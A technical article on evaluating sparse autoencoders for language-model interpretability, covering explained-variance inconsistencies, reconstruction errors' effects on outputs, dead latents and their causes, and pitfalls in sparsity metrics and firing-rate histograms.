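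An SAE can score −184 on a quarter of its tokens and 0.770 overall because the two scores have different denominators, as Naihin and Stambler explain in a footnote. The score for the highest quarter divides the error by the variance within that quarter, and the overall score divides it by the variance of all tokens. If activations in the highest quarter differ little from one another, an error can be very large relative to their variance but modest relative to the variance of all tokens.

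The explanation is possible in principle, but it would require a quarter of all the tokens in a sample of web text to produce almost the same activation. An overall score of 0.770 leaves a total error of $0.23V$, where $V$ is the overall variance. Even if the highest quarter accounts for all of that error, the mean squared error there is at most $0.23V / 0.25 = 0.92V$. According to the slice score, this error is 184.5 times the variance within the quarter, so that variance would be at most $0.92V/184.5$, or about 0.5% of $V$. Massive activations are nearly constant, but they are far too rare to fill a quarter of the sample.

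The length of the reconstructions gives another test that doesn't depend on the variance within the slice. If a reconstruction is 9.5 times as long as the activation, the two are at least 8.5 activation lengths apart, whatever their directions. The squared error is then at least $8.5^2 \approx 72$ times the squared norm of the activation. Tokens in the highest quarter have at least the average squared norm, which $V$ cannot exceed. If the ratio of 9.5 holds for every token in the quarter, that quarter alone contributes at least $0.25 \times 72 = 18$ to the sum, so the overall score would be at most −17.

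The length ratio of 9.5 and the explained variance of −184 are consistent. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as the original has a squared error between 72 and 110 times the original's squared norm. Dividing by 184.5 gives a variance within the quarter of 39% to 60% of its mean squared norm, which is ordinary and far from the tiny variance that the footnote's explanation requires. The ratio may be an average dominated by a few extreme tokens, which would weaken the second test. The first test would still stand, because it uses only the two explained variance scores.

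So the overall score and the slice score probably come from different tokens or different ways of averaging. The appendices support this but do not settle it. The overall score appears in a table of SAEBench's core metrics, alongside the scores for how well the model's outputs survive. The quarter scores are labeled as a separate experiment and use a single seed. Overall scores from three seeds differed by only about 0.0002, so the choice of seed does not explain the gap. The training recipe lists two million held-out tokens for evaluation, but Naihin and Stambler do not state whether both figures use them, or whether either figure leaves out special or extreme tokens. They also give two values for the cosine SAE's length ratio in the highest quarter, 0.55 in a caption and about 1 in an appendix.

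Much of this pattern could come from a few massive activations that were included in the slice analysis but not in the overall score. If so, the failure affects very few tokens, and reporting it for the "highest quarter" makes it look far more common than it is. Separate scores for the top 1% and top 0.1% by norm would show whether this is the case, as would an overall score computed from the same records as the slices.

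### The size of an error and its effect on the model

A reconstruction 9.5 times too long may do less harm than its squared error suggests. Squared error splits exactly into a part for length and a part for direction:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \left(\lVert \hat{x} \rVert - \lVert x \rVert\right)^2 + 2\,\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and its reconstruction. A reconstruction with exactly the right direction and 9.5 times the right length has an error of about 72 squared norms. With the right length and a cosine of 0.88, the error is only 0.24, yet the model may suffer more from it.

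The reason is normalization, which rescales the activation to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward step in Qwen3-8B, so the step receives the same input even if the reconstruction was too long. This only partly protects the model, because each step adds its output to the activation from before rescaling. When that activation is 9.5 times too long, the output counts for only about a tenth of what it should, so later layers have less influence on the result.

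Naihin and Stambler measured how much norm matters by swapping either the norms or the directions of activations between 500 pairs of random tokens. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping norms, as measured by KL divergence. But two random tokens usually have similar norms, so most of the norm swaps were mild. In a harsher test, they multiplied the norm by factors from 0.5 to 5 and compared the effect with that of a random direction. The random direction was only 3.5 times as disruptive at layer 18, and 2.2 times at layer 9. The model was more sensitive to direction in both tests, but neither included a norm 9.5 times too large.

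When whole reconstructions replaced the original activations, the standard and cosine SAEs preserved the model's outputs almost equally well. Their KL scores were all between 0.984 and 0.985, on a scale where 1 means no change in the outputs. The oversized reconstructions might be harmless, but the evaluation might also have left out the worst tokens or hidden their effect in the average.

The SAEs differed much more in how well they found concepts. When a classifier could use only one latent, it was right 66.7% of the time with the standard SAE and 81.3% with the cosine SAE whose latents had their own exponents, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. To find the source of the gap, Naihin and Stambler paired latents from the two dictionaries that fired on the same tokens and pointed the same way. When they restricted both SAEs to the 8,661 paired latents, the gap shrank to 2 points. The standard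 SAE had another 55,789 latents with no partner, and 86% of their firings were on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms. Slicing by norm therefore pointed to a weakness in the dictionary that had not shown up in explained variance or KL divergence.

This weakness affects the model's outputs when someone edits the latents. Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 latents most useful for detecting a concept and measured how the model's output scores changed. The intended change was similar for the standard SAE (0.44) and the cosine SAE (0.37), but the unintended change was 0.30 for the standard SAE and 0.017 for the cosine SAE. Delisle and Tan describe a mechanism that could contribute to side effects like these. Several latents can jointly reconstruct one dominant direction while their other components cancel out. The full reconstruction is then accurate, but removing one latent breaks the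 cancellation. In GPT-2, removing a single latent could raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 17%.

Ordinary reconstruction errors can also do more harm than their size suggests. In 2024, a researcher working with GPT-2 small compared each SAE reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. Over two million tokens, reconstructions of the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors. The ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7 for the outputs of attention layers. The whole distribution had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers. Still, some reconstructions were about as harmful as a random vector, while others were far worse. The result also depends on how the random vectors are matched. When another researcher matched them by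 angle instead of distance, they did more damage than the SAE reconstructions at the output of GPT-2's first attention layer.

Calculus gives a plausible reason for the main finding. For a small error, the change in the model's loss is approximately

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g^{\top}(\hat{x} - x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to $g$, so this term is close to zero. An SAE's errors are not random. Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that a linear function of the activation can predict much of the error. Errors with that much structure could line up with directions that the model uses.

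Explained variance can rise even when the error grows. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 research log, describes SAEs trained with eight active latents per token on the middle layers of two Pythia models. Explained variance was 0.807 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.961 for the one with 410 million. The bigger model's squared error per token was nearly four times as large, but its score was higher because the variance of its activations was 18 times as large. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and 76.5% in the bigger one. The gap between those two increases is weak evidence, since the confidence intervals overlap and the bigger model's SAE may have needed more training. With 32 active latents and ten times as much training, the loss rose less in the bigger model.

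Evaluators therefore need to record the size of an error separately from its effect. To measure a slice's effect, they can substitute reconstructions only at that slice's tokens and record the KL divergence there and at the tokens that follow. The later tokens matter because they often attend heavily to the first token, so a bad reconstruction of it may harm predictions elsewhere in the text. In the GPT-2 experiment, the researcher substituted one token at a time and followed the effect over the next 16 positions. The gap between SAE errors and random errors persisted throughout.

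Slices defined by a single rare token need more data than they usually get, and their means need confidence intervals. A mean over five cases is ten times as noisy as a mean over 500, so rare tokens will turn up at both ends of a ranking by chance. The GPT-2 researcher listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gap between SAE and random errors, among those that occurred at least five times. Many looked rare, and a reader suggested that the model might know little about them. Across all tokens, however, the correlation between frequency and gap was about zero.

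## Counting latents that never fire

A latent that never fires is dead. It takes up a place in the dictionary but represents nothing, and breaking reconstruction error down by token cannot reveal it because it contributes to no reconstruction. About 65% of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet never fired in a test of ten million tokens, yet the SAE explained at least 65% of the variance.

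### Why a dead latent stays dead

A latent's pre-activation $z_i$ is its value before the encoder applies $\sigma$, so its strength is $f_i = \sigma(z_i)$. Let $d_i$ be the latent's direction in the decoder and $w_i$ its weights in the encoder. On one token, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = 2 f_i\,(\hat{x} - x), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = 2\,\sigma'(z_i)\,\big[d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - x)\big]\,x$$

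When the latent is inactive, $f_i$ is zero, so the direction gets no gradient. A slightly higher pre-activation would still give a strength of zero, so the slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ is also zero and the encoder weights get no gradient either. A latent that is inactive on every training token therefore never updates. It can become active only if something else changes, such as a bias that all latents share or, in a TopK SAE, the strengths of the other latents.

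Standard scores miss dead latents for a similar reason. Deleting every latent that was silent on the test tokens would leave each reconstruction unchanged, along with explained variance, mean L0 and KL divergence. Dead latents can still hurt reconstruction indirectly, since a dictionary with more live latents might reconstruct better, and Gao and colleagues report substantially worse squared error when many latents die. But a reader can only see this effect by comparing the SAE with an otherwise identical one that has fewer dead latents.

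### How long a latent has to be silent

Nobody can test a latent on all possible text, so "dead" always means silent over some number of tokens, called the window. If a latent fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently, the chance that it stays silent for $W$ tokens is

$$(1-f)^W \approx e^{-fW}$$

A latent that fires once per 10 million tokens on average looks dead in $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of 10-million-token windows, 90% of one-million-token windows, and 99% of 100,000-token windows. To keep the chance of this mistake below 5%, the window has to be about three times the average gap between firings, or 30 million tokens here. Real firings also cluster within documents. If this latent's firings came ten at a time, 90% of 10-million-token windows would contain none of them.

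The right window depends on the dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, count dead latents over 100,000 examples and show that the counts level off at about that point. Their SAEs have 8,192 latents, 64 of them active at a time, so the average latent fires on nearly 1% of tokens. The 34-million-latent dictionary had fewer than 300 active latents per token, so its average latent fired less than once in 110,000 tokens, and a window of 100,000 tokens would be far too short for it.

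A latent that fires occasionally may still be useless. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. When they allowed only 15 active latents per input, many latents in BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, appeared dead over a million samples. These latents did fire, but at intervals much longer than a million samples, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution. The benchmark's design supports this, because its rarest feature occurs about once in 2,000 samples, or roughly 500 times in a million. A latent that is silent for a million samples therefore cannot be tracking a rare feature. In a language model, the true features are unknown, so an evaluator cannot rule out that a silent latent tracks a rare one.

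Counting over two windows helps to separate rare latents from dead ones. If 30% of latents are silent over 10 million tokens and 22% are silent over 100 million, at least 8% of latents are rare rather than dead. Rare latents may also appear as a separate cluster in a histogram of firing rates.

### Dead shares in large dictionaries

The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer and called a latent dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens.

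| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents that fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many fired. Some of the latents that didn't fire may have been rare rather than dead. Even if every latent had fired equally often, each would have fired fewer than 90 times in the test, and firing rates in real dictionaries are far from equal.

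Gao and colleagues used the same window and found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures. With two countermeasures, only 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. First, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. Second, they added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains a selection of dead latents to reconstruct the live latents' reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues also found the transposed initialization important for avoiding dead latents in the SAEs they trained for SAEBench.

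### Latents that are dead before training starts

These remedies work much better on some models than on others. With the same settings, Simon and colleagues got almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but over 70% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

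They trace the difference to entries of the activation that have a large, nearly constant value on every token, unlike massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The other entries then hardly affect whether a latent fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large entry gets +10 from it on every token and always fires, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

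In general, let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $s$ the list of standard deviations, one for each entry. Before training, the biases are zero, so the pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every token, while the signal depends on what the token is. Simon and colleagues define

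$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

and show that the share of latents dead at the start depends on the model only through this ratio.

The encoder weights start as random vectors of length 1. In $d$ dimensions, the product of such a vector with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Shifts therefore vary across latents with a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and a latent's signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about $\lVert s \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where

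$$C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$$

and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A latent with a shift below $-C\,\lVert s \rVert/\sqrt{d}$ never gets above zero on any of the $N$ tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $d$ and gives the share that are dead by ReLU:

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to rank among the top $k$ of $n$ latents on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, shifts differ so much more than signals that nearly the same latents come out on top every time. The bar is then roughly constant, at the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed. It lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero, and a strong signal can make up a shortfall of at most $C/\gamma$. The share dead by TopK is therefore

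$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

$C$ is 4.26 for $N = 100{,}000$, and $t_k$ is 2.42 for $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$. At $\gamma = 15$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.284, so $\Phi(-0.284)$, or 39% of latents, are dead by ReLU, and $\Phi(2.42 - 0.284)$, or 98%, are dead by TopK. The 98% includes the 39%, because a latent that never gets above zero never passes the higher TopK threshold. About 135 of the 8,192 latents are left, and the ones with the largest shifts fire on almost every token.

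| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The length of the window barely affects these predictions. At $\gamma = 15$, increasing it from 10,000 tokens to a million lowers the predicted share of latents that are dead by ReLU only from 40% to 38%.

### Testing the formulas

AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents in each were dead at initialization, as the formula predicts. Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of latents dead at initialization in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, with no parameters fitted to the data. A rank correlation only shows that $\gamma$ puts the layers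 in roughly the right order. The predicted percentages can still be wrong, and in some protein layers with a $\gamma$ between 5 and 15, the share dead by ReLU was 5 to 15% lower than predicted.

The formula assumes that signals are normally distributed. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal over 100,000 tokens was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. These rare extremes activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

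Tokens with large norms can also make $\gamma$ look too small, because they inflate the standard deviations more than the mean. Simon and colleagues therefore normalize each token before measuring $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, which has the wrong sign.

They trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested, so $\gamma$ is not an obvious explanation for the 65% in Claude 3 Sonnet. Those SAEs were also thousands of times smaller.

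### Why the auxiliary loss fails when γ is high

The SAEs in this study subtract a learned bias from the activation before encoding it and add the bias back after decoding. If this bias reached $\mu$, the shift would disappear. Training moves the bias toward $\mu$, but slowly. The gradient for the encoder weights scales with the size of the activation, but the gradient for the bias does not, so live latents learn to reconstruct the mean long before the bias does. Little error is then left to move the bias further.

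To follow the recovery, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations with a chosen $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 20$, latents that were dead by TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, as the latents above them weakened. Latents that were dead by ReLU took far longer, and never revived when the researchers froze the bias. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, the bias covered 99% of the distance to the mean within about 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or above, it covered only 50 to 70% after two million steps, and 75 to 90% of latents were still dead.

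AuxK does not speed up the recovery, because it applies ReLU before it uses the dead latents, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. It does prevent a side effect of the recovery, in which some live latents lose strength, drop below zero and die. At moderate $\gamma$, these new deaths make up much of the problem, so AuxK helps a lot. At $\gamma = 30$ and above, most latents that are dead by ReLU were dead from the start, and AuxK can do little about them.

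Dead latents can also recover at different speeds in two models with the same $\gamma$, because the bias has to move a distance equal to the norm of $\mu$. In one comparison, about 98% of latents were dead at the start in both ESM3 and AlphaFold3, but the norm of the mean activation was 160 times as large in AlphaFold3. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

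### Mean-centering and its exceptions

Mean-centering starts the bias at the center of the activations, so the shift is zero from the first step. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents dead at initialization from 98% to under 5%. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with mean-centering.

The extra latents were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7 (F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct). A centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of the concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered SAE with 8,192 latents.

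The choice of center matters because a few tokens can distort the arithmetic mean. In 4 of the 19 models, tokens with extreme norms pulled the mean away from where most activations lie. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centering on the arithmetic mean raised the share of latents dead at initialization from 58% to 92%. Centering on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, lowered it to zero. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default.

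For Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 73% of latents were still dead at initialization after centering, and about 58% were dead after training. Four of the model's 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance, so latents that don't align with those four rarely reach the top $k$. Whitening the activations, which rescales them to have equal variance in every direction, left no dead latents at initialization.

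### When the true directions resemble one another

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that latents die because the directions an SAE has to learn are too similar, a property called coherence. They built artificial data from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 directions active in each input. Each direction mixes an independent part $u_j$ with a part $v$ that all of them share:

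$$d_j \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\;v$$

With $\rho = 0$, all the SAE designs worked reasonably well, though a TopK SAE already had some dead latents. With $\rho = 0.9$, 97.7% of the TopK SAE's latents were dead at 16 active latents per input, and 96.5% were dead at 32. In a dictionary of 1,024 latents, 97.7% dead leaves about 24 that still fire. The researchers' own design, which combines a reweighted sparsity penalty with a penalty on squared strengths, had about 41% dead latents and explained more of the variance than TopK in both cases.

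The result shows how badly plain TopK can fail, but it is weaker evidence about TopK as people normally use it, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained all the SAEs without an auxiliary loss. Coherence may not be the only cause either. If the strengths in the artificial data are all positive, the shared parts of the 16 active directions add up, while the independent parts mostly cancel. The data then have a large mean along $v$ and a high $\gamma$, which would kill latents in the way Simon and colleagues describe. Repeating the experiment with centered data would separate the two explanations.

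Chaudhry and colleagues also trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, again without an auxiliary loss.

| Target number of active latents | TopK: dead | TopK: explained variance | New design: dead | New design: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 0.505 | 55.4% | 0.199 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 0.580 | 45.0% | 0.400 |
| 128 | 80.3% | 0.656 | 39.3% | 0.469 |

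Anyone who ranked these SAEs by explained variance would choose the one with more dead latents every time. That might be the right choice, since at 32 active latents TopK explains half the variance with about 15,700 live latents, while the new design explains a fifth of it with about 58,500. On the smaller model Pythia-70M, TopK again had higher explained variance throughout, but it had more dead latents at 32 and 128 active latents and fewer at 16. Explained variance and the share of dead latents measure different things, so neither can substitute for the other. Chaudhry and colleagues add that some of the inactivity at this scale may come from limited sampling, since a very specialized latent may need more text to fire than the training run contained.

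### How dead latents distort other scores

Dead latents can make an SAE look better on other measures. SAEBench found this with absorption, a fault in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of words that begin with S but miss "short", because the latent for "short" already includes the first-letter direction.

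To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe to find the direction $p$ that represents a word's first letter. They then compare how much the letter's main latents and other, absorbing latents contribute along that direction:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

They average this over all the words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, counting words that show no absorption as zero. The score they publish is one minus that average, so a higher score means less absorption.

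In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs, and wrote that the field's move to TopK and JumpReLU had made the problem significantly worse. After improving their training method for ReLU SAEs, they reported in March 2025 that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all, and attributed the earlier result to a high percentage of dead latents. A dead latent cannot absorb anything, which could plausibly explain the earlier result. If the latent for "short" never forms, the latent for "starts with S" has to cover that word, and the dictionary gets a good absorption score because it failed to learn "short".

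Karvonen and colleagues also changed the absorption measure between the two releases to include partial absorption, so comparing the releases does not isolate the effect of the correction. But there was a warning sign from the beginning, because the December post mentioned, in a passage about plans for future training, that the ReLU SAEs had many dead latents.

SAEBench leaves dead latents out of the sample it uses for explanation scores, so a dictionary of 65,000 latents with 80% dead can get the same mean score as one with none dead, even though the first mean describes only 13,000 latents. Comparisons between dictionary sizes can also mislead, because the stated size may be several times the number of latents in use. Evaluators should report the number of live latents next to any score that averages over latents.

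A low number of dead latents is not evidence that an SAE is good, either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs never had a dead latent and explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly.

### When a dead latent is harmless

A latent that never fires cannot mislead anyone. It uses memory and computing time, but a user can delete it without changing any result. If a dictionary has more latents than the data require, some will have nothing to represent, so a high share of dead latents may only mean that the researcher made the dictionary too large.

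To test whether dead latents are lost capacity, an evaluator can train a second SAE with the same settings and a remedy for dead latents, then check whether the revived latents represent anything new. On ESM3, centering raised the number of captured concepts from 73 to 127 at the same size of 8,192 latents, so the dead latents in the uncentered SAE were lost capacity. They would have been harmless if the revived latents had only duplicated existing ones, and the share of dead latents alone cannot distinguish these cases.

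Latents that never fire in the test but do fire in use are more of a concern. An evaluator who counts dead latents on web text may delete or ignore one that responds only to, say, a certain kind of exploit code. If the evaluator deletes it, the SAE can no longer represent that code. If it stays, it has no description, because there were no firings to base one on, and it fires on the sort of rare input that a safety monitor should catch. The count should therefore include text from the intended use, and the evaluator should keep a list of the latents that never fired, so that an operator can investigate if one does.

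## Reading average sparsity and firing-rate histograms

A dictionary with no dead latents can still waste most of its capacity. In a replication of Anthropic's 2023 SAE work, about 60% of the latents fired rarely and had almost the same encoder direction. Researchers usually summarize how latents fire with mean L0 and a histogram of firing rates. These latents barely affect mean L0, and in the histogram they look like ordinary rare latents.

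The two summaries are closely related. If $r_i$ is the firing rate of latent $i$, adding up the rates of all $n$ latents gives

$$\text{mean L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Dividing mean L0 by $n$ therefore gives the average firing rate. It carries no information about how widely the rates vary.

### When the training method sets the mean

In a BatchTopK SAE, the researcher chooses mean L0 before training, so it is weak evidence of what the SAE learned. *MetaSAEs* (2026) compares two training recipes that both use BatchTopK with an average of 64 active latents per token. This makes their mean firing rates equal, so the paper compares the full distributions of firing rates and how often latents fire together.

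Average L0 can also hide large differences between tokens. Naihin and Stambler trained their SAEs with a budget of 80 active latents per token. On tokens where latents found only in the cosine SAE's dictionary fire, the standard SAE had 328 active latents on average and the cosine SAE had 122. If the standard SAE's overall mean stays near 80, at most 24% of tokens can have that many active latents. If 10% do, the other 90% average about 52.

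The choice of tokens makes the 328 hard to interpret. About 55,000 of the cosine SAE's 65,536 latents have no match in the standard dictionary, so almost every token probably activates at least one of them. A plain average over those tokens should then be close to 80 for both SAEs. The figure may be higher because tokens with many active latents were counted more than once, or because the selection was narrower than the description suggests. The 328 is good evidence that the standard SAE spreads its latents unevenly, but we would need percentiles of L0 over all tokens to see how many tokens are affected.

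### Thresholds that drift

A JumpReLU SAE learns its thresholds, so its mean L0 results from training and is worth checking. Goodfire trained one such design at three levels of precision, with the same data, recipe, sparsity coefficient and target of 100 active latents per token.

| Optimizer state | Mean L0 |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 17.32 |
| 8-bit | 69.76 |
| 8-bit with stochastic rounding | 86.29 |

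The training loss did not reflect this. One plausible reason is that a run with more active latents has a higher sparsity penalty but a lower reconstruction error.

Checking mean L0 does reveal a problem, since identical settings should not give a fivefold difference, but it doesn't show which run went wrong. The run closest to the target used 8-bit state, and the full-precision run was the furthest away. Goodfire found the cause by measuring the updates to the thresholds, which were about 13 times smaller with 8-bit state because rounding erased most of each change. In a shorter test, mean L0 was 20 with full precision, 331 with 8-bit state, and 27 when only the thresholds kept full-precision state. The evidence for this explanation comes from one seed.

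Sparsity can also change after training. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) studies cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. With BatchTopK applied across all layers, the transcoder had 360 active latents per token in training but 289 at inference, and the share of unexplained variance rose from 26.98% to 29.04%.

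The drop comes from the thresholds that replace batch selection after training. Each latent's threshold is the average, over the training batches in which it fired, of its smallest strength that survived selection. Because firings come in bursts, the average reflects the batches where the latent was most active, and the threshold ends up too high. The bias is worst for rare latents, so an evaluator should compare each latent's firing rate, as well as the overall mean, before and after the switch to thresholds.

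Zhuo and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU transcoder with a target of 360 active latents, using the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^{*}}\,(L_0 - L^{*})^2$$

where $L^{*}$ is the target. The pull toward the target weakens in proportion to the remaining gap. Training therefore stalled at 452, where the pull no longer outweighed the benefit of extra latents. A paper that reports only the target would understate L0 by a fifth.

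### Sparsity in different layers

The transcoders cover 36 layers, so a total of 360 latents averages ten per layer. Zhuo and colleagues' own design ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token.

| Design | Active latents per token | Range across layers | Unexplained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 10 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
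| Ranked across layers | 360 | 0.90 to 14.36 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 1.35 to 28.49 | 32.17% | 41.2% |

A low count of active latents in one layer is not necessarily a fault. In the ranked design, the last layer averages 0.90 active latents of its own, but latents in earlier layers help reconstruct its output. Layer 16 has the most active latents and is in the part of the model that is hardest to reconstruct. With ten active latents in every layer, unexplained variance exceeds 40% in layers 15 to 19.

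The averages for the first two designs differ by only 0.57 percentage points, but the difference in a single layer can be larger. The ranked design is better in 27 layers, by up to 2.0 points, and worse in the last nine, by up to 2.2 points. Someone studying how a model makes its final choice of word might therefore prefer the design with the worse average.

### How a histogram merges different groups

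An evaluator builds a firing-rate histogram by running the SAE on a sample of tokens and counting how often each latent fires. Dividing each count by the number of tokens gives that latent's firing rate. The rates can range from one in ten to one in ten million, so the evaluator usually bins their base-10 logarithms and plots the number of latents in each bin.

Dead latents are hard to show on a log-scale histogram because their firing rate is zero, which has no logarithm. Some plotting code drops them, so a dictionary that is 80% dead can have a histogram of the same shape as one with no dead latents. Other code adds a tiny number to every rate before taking the logarithm, which puts the dead latents in a spike at the left edge. In one published histogram, a spike at −6.5 represents latents that never fired, but a reader could easily mistake them for latents that fire once in three million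 tokens. The number of dead latents should therefore appear next to the plot.

A histogram can also hide a small group of latents because its bar is too short to notice easily. In one JumpReLU SAE with about 131,000 latents, fewer than 80 (under 0.06%) had very high firing rates. If the tallest bar contains 20,000 latents, a bar of 80 is only 0.4% as tall. But 80 latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would add 24 to mean L0. Plotting the counts on a logarithmic scale makes short bars easier to see, and listing the latents that fire most often also helps.

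Pooling latents from several layers can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose two research groups each release dictionaries for two layers of a model, with 1,000 latents per layer.

| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 500 latents at 1%, 500 at 0.01% | 1,000 latents at 1% |
| Layer 2 | 500 latents at 1%, 500 at 0.01% | 1,000 latents at 0.01% |
| Pooled histogram | 1,000 at 1%, 1,000 at 0.01% | 1,000 at 1%, 1,000 at 0.01% |
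| Mean L0 in layer 1 | 5.05 | 10 |
| Mean L0 in layer 2 | 5.05 | 0.1 |

The pooled histograms are identical, and so is mean L0 averaged over the layers. But in layer 2 of release B, at least 90% of tokens have no active latent. Pooling several seeds can hide a failed training run in the same way.

Even a histogram for a single dictionary doesn't show which latents fire together. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens. If they fire independently, about 63% of tokens have at least one active latent. If they all fire on the same tokens, 0.1% of tokens have all 1,000 active and the rest have none. In both cases, the histogram is a single bar and mean L0 is 1.

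### Nine thousand latents with one encoder direction

Something close to this second case has happened in practice. When Anthropic trained very wide SAEs on a one-layer language model in 2023, most latents fell into a cluster with very low firing rates. Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and described the results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on two billion tokens of activations from the model's 2,048 feed-forward neurons.

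The histogram had two clear humps, with about 40% of latents firing at ordinary rates and about 60% firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda found no truly dead latents. The rare latents he looked at had no obvious meaning and hardly affected performance. Loss recovered was 92% with them and 91% without.

Of the roughly 9,800 rare latents, 97.5% had encoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. The histogram doesn't show this similarity, so from the histogram alone, the latents could have been detectors for different rare concepts, which a large dictionary is supposed to contain. On one input, 95% of the rare latents (about 9,300) fired at once, although their firing rates imply an average of less than one active per token. Nanda chose this input because its activation was extreme in the shared direction, so it doesn't show how often such mass firings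 occur.

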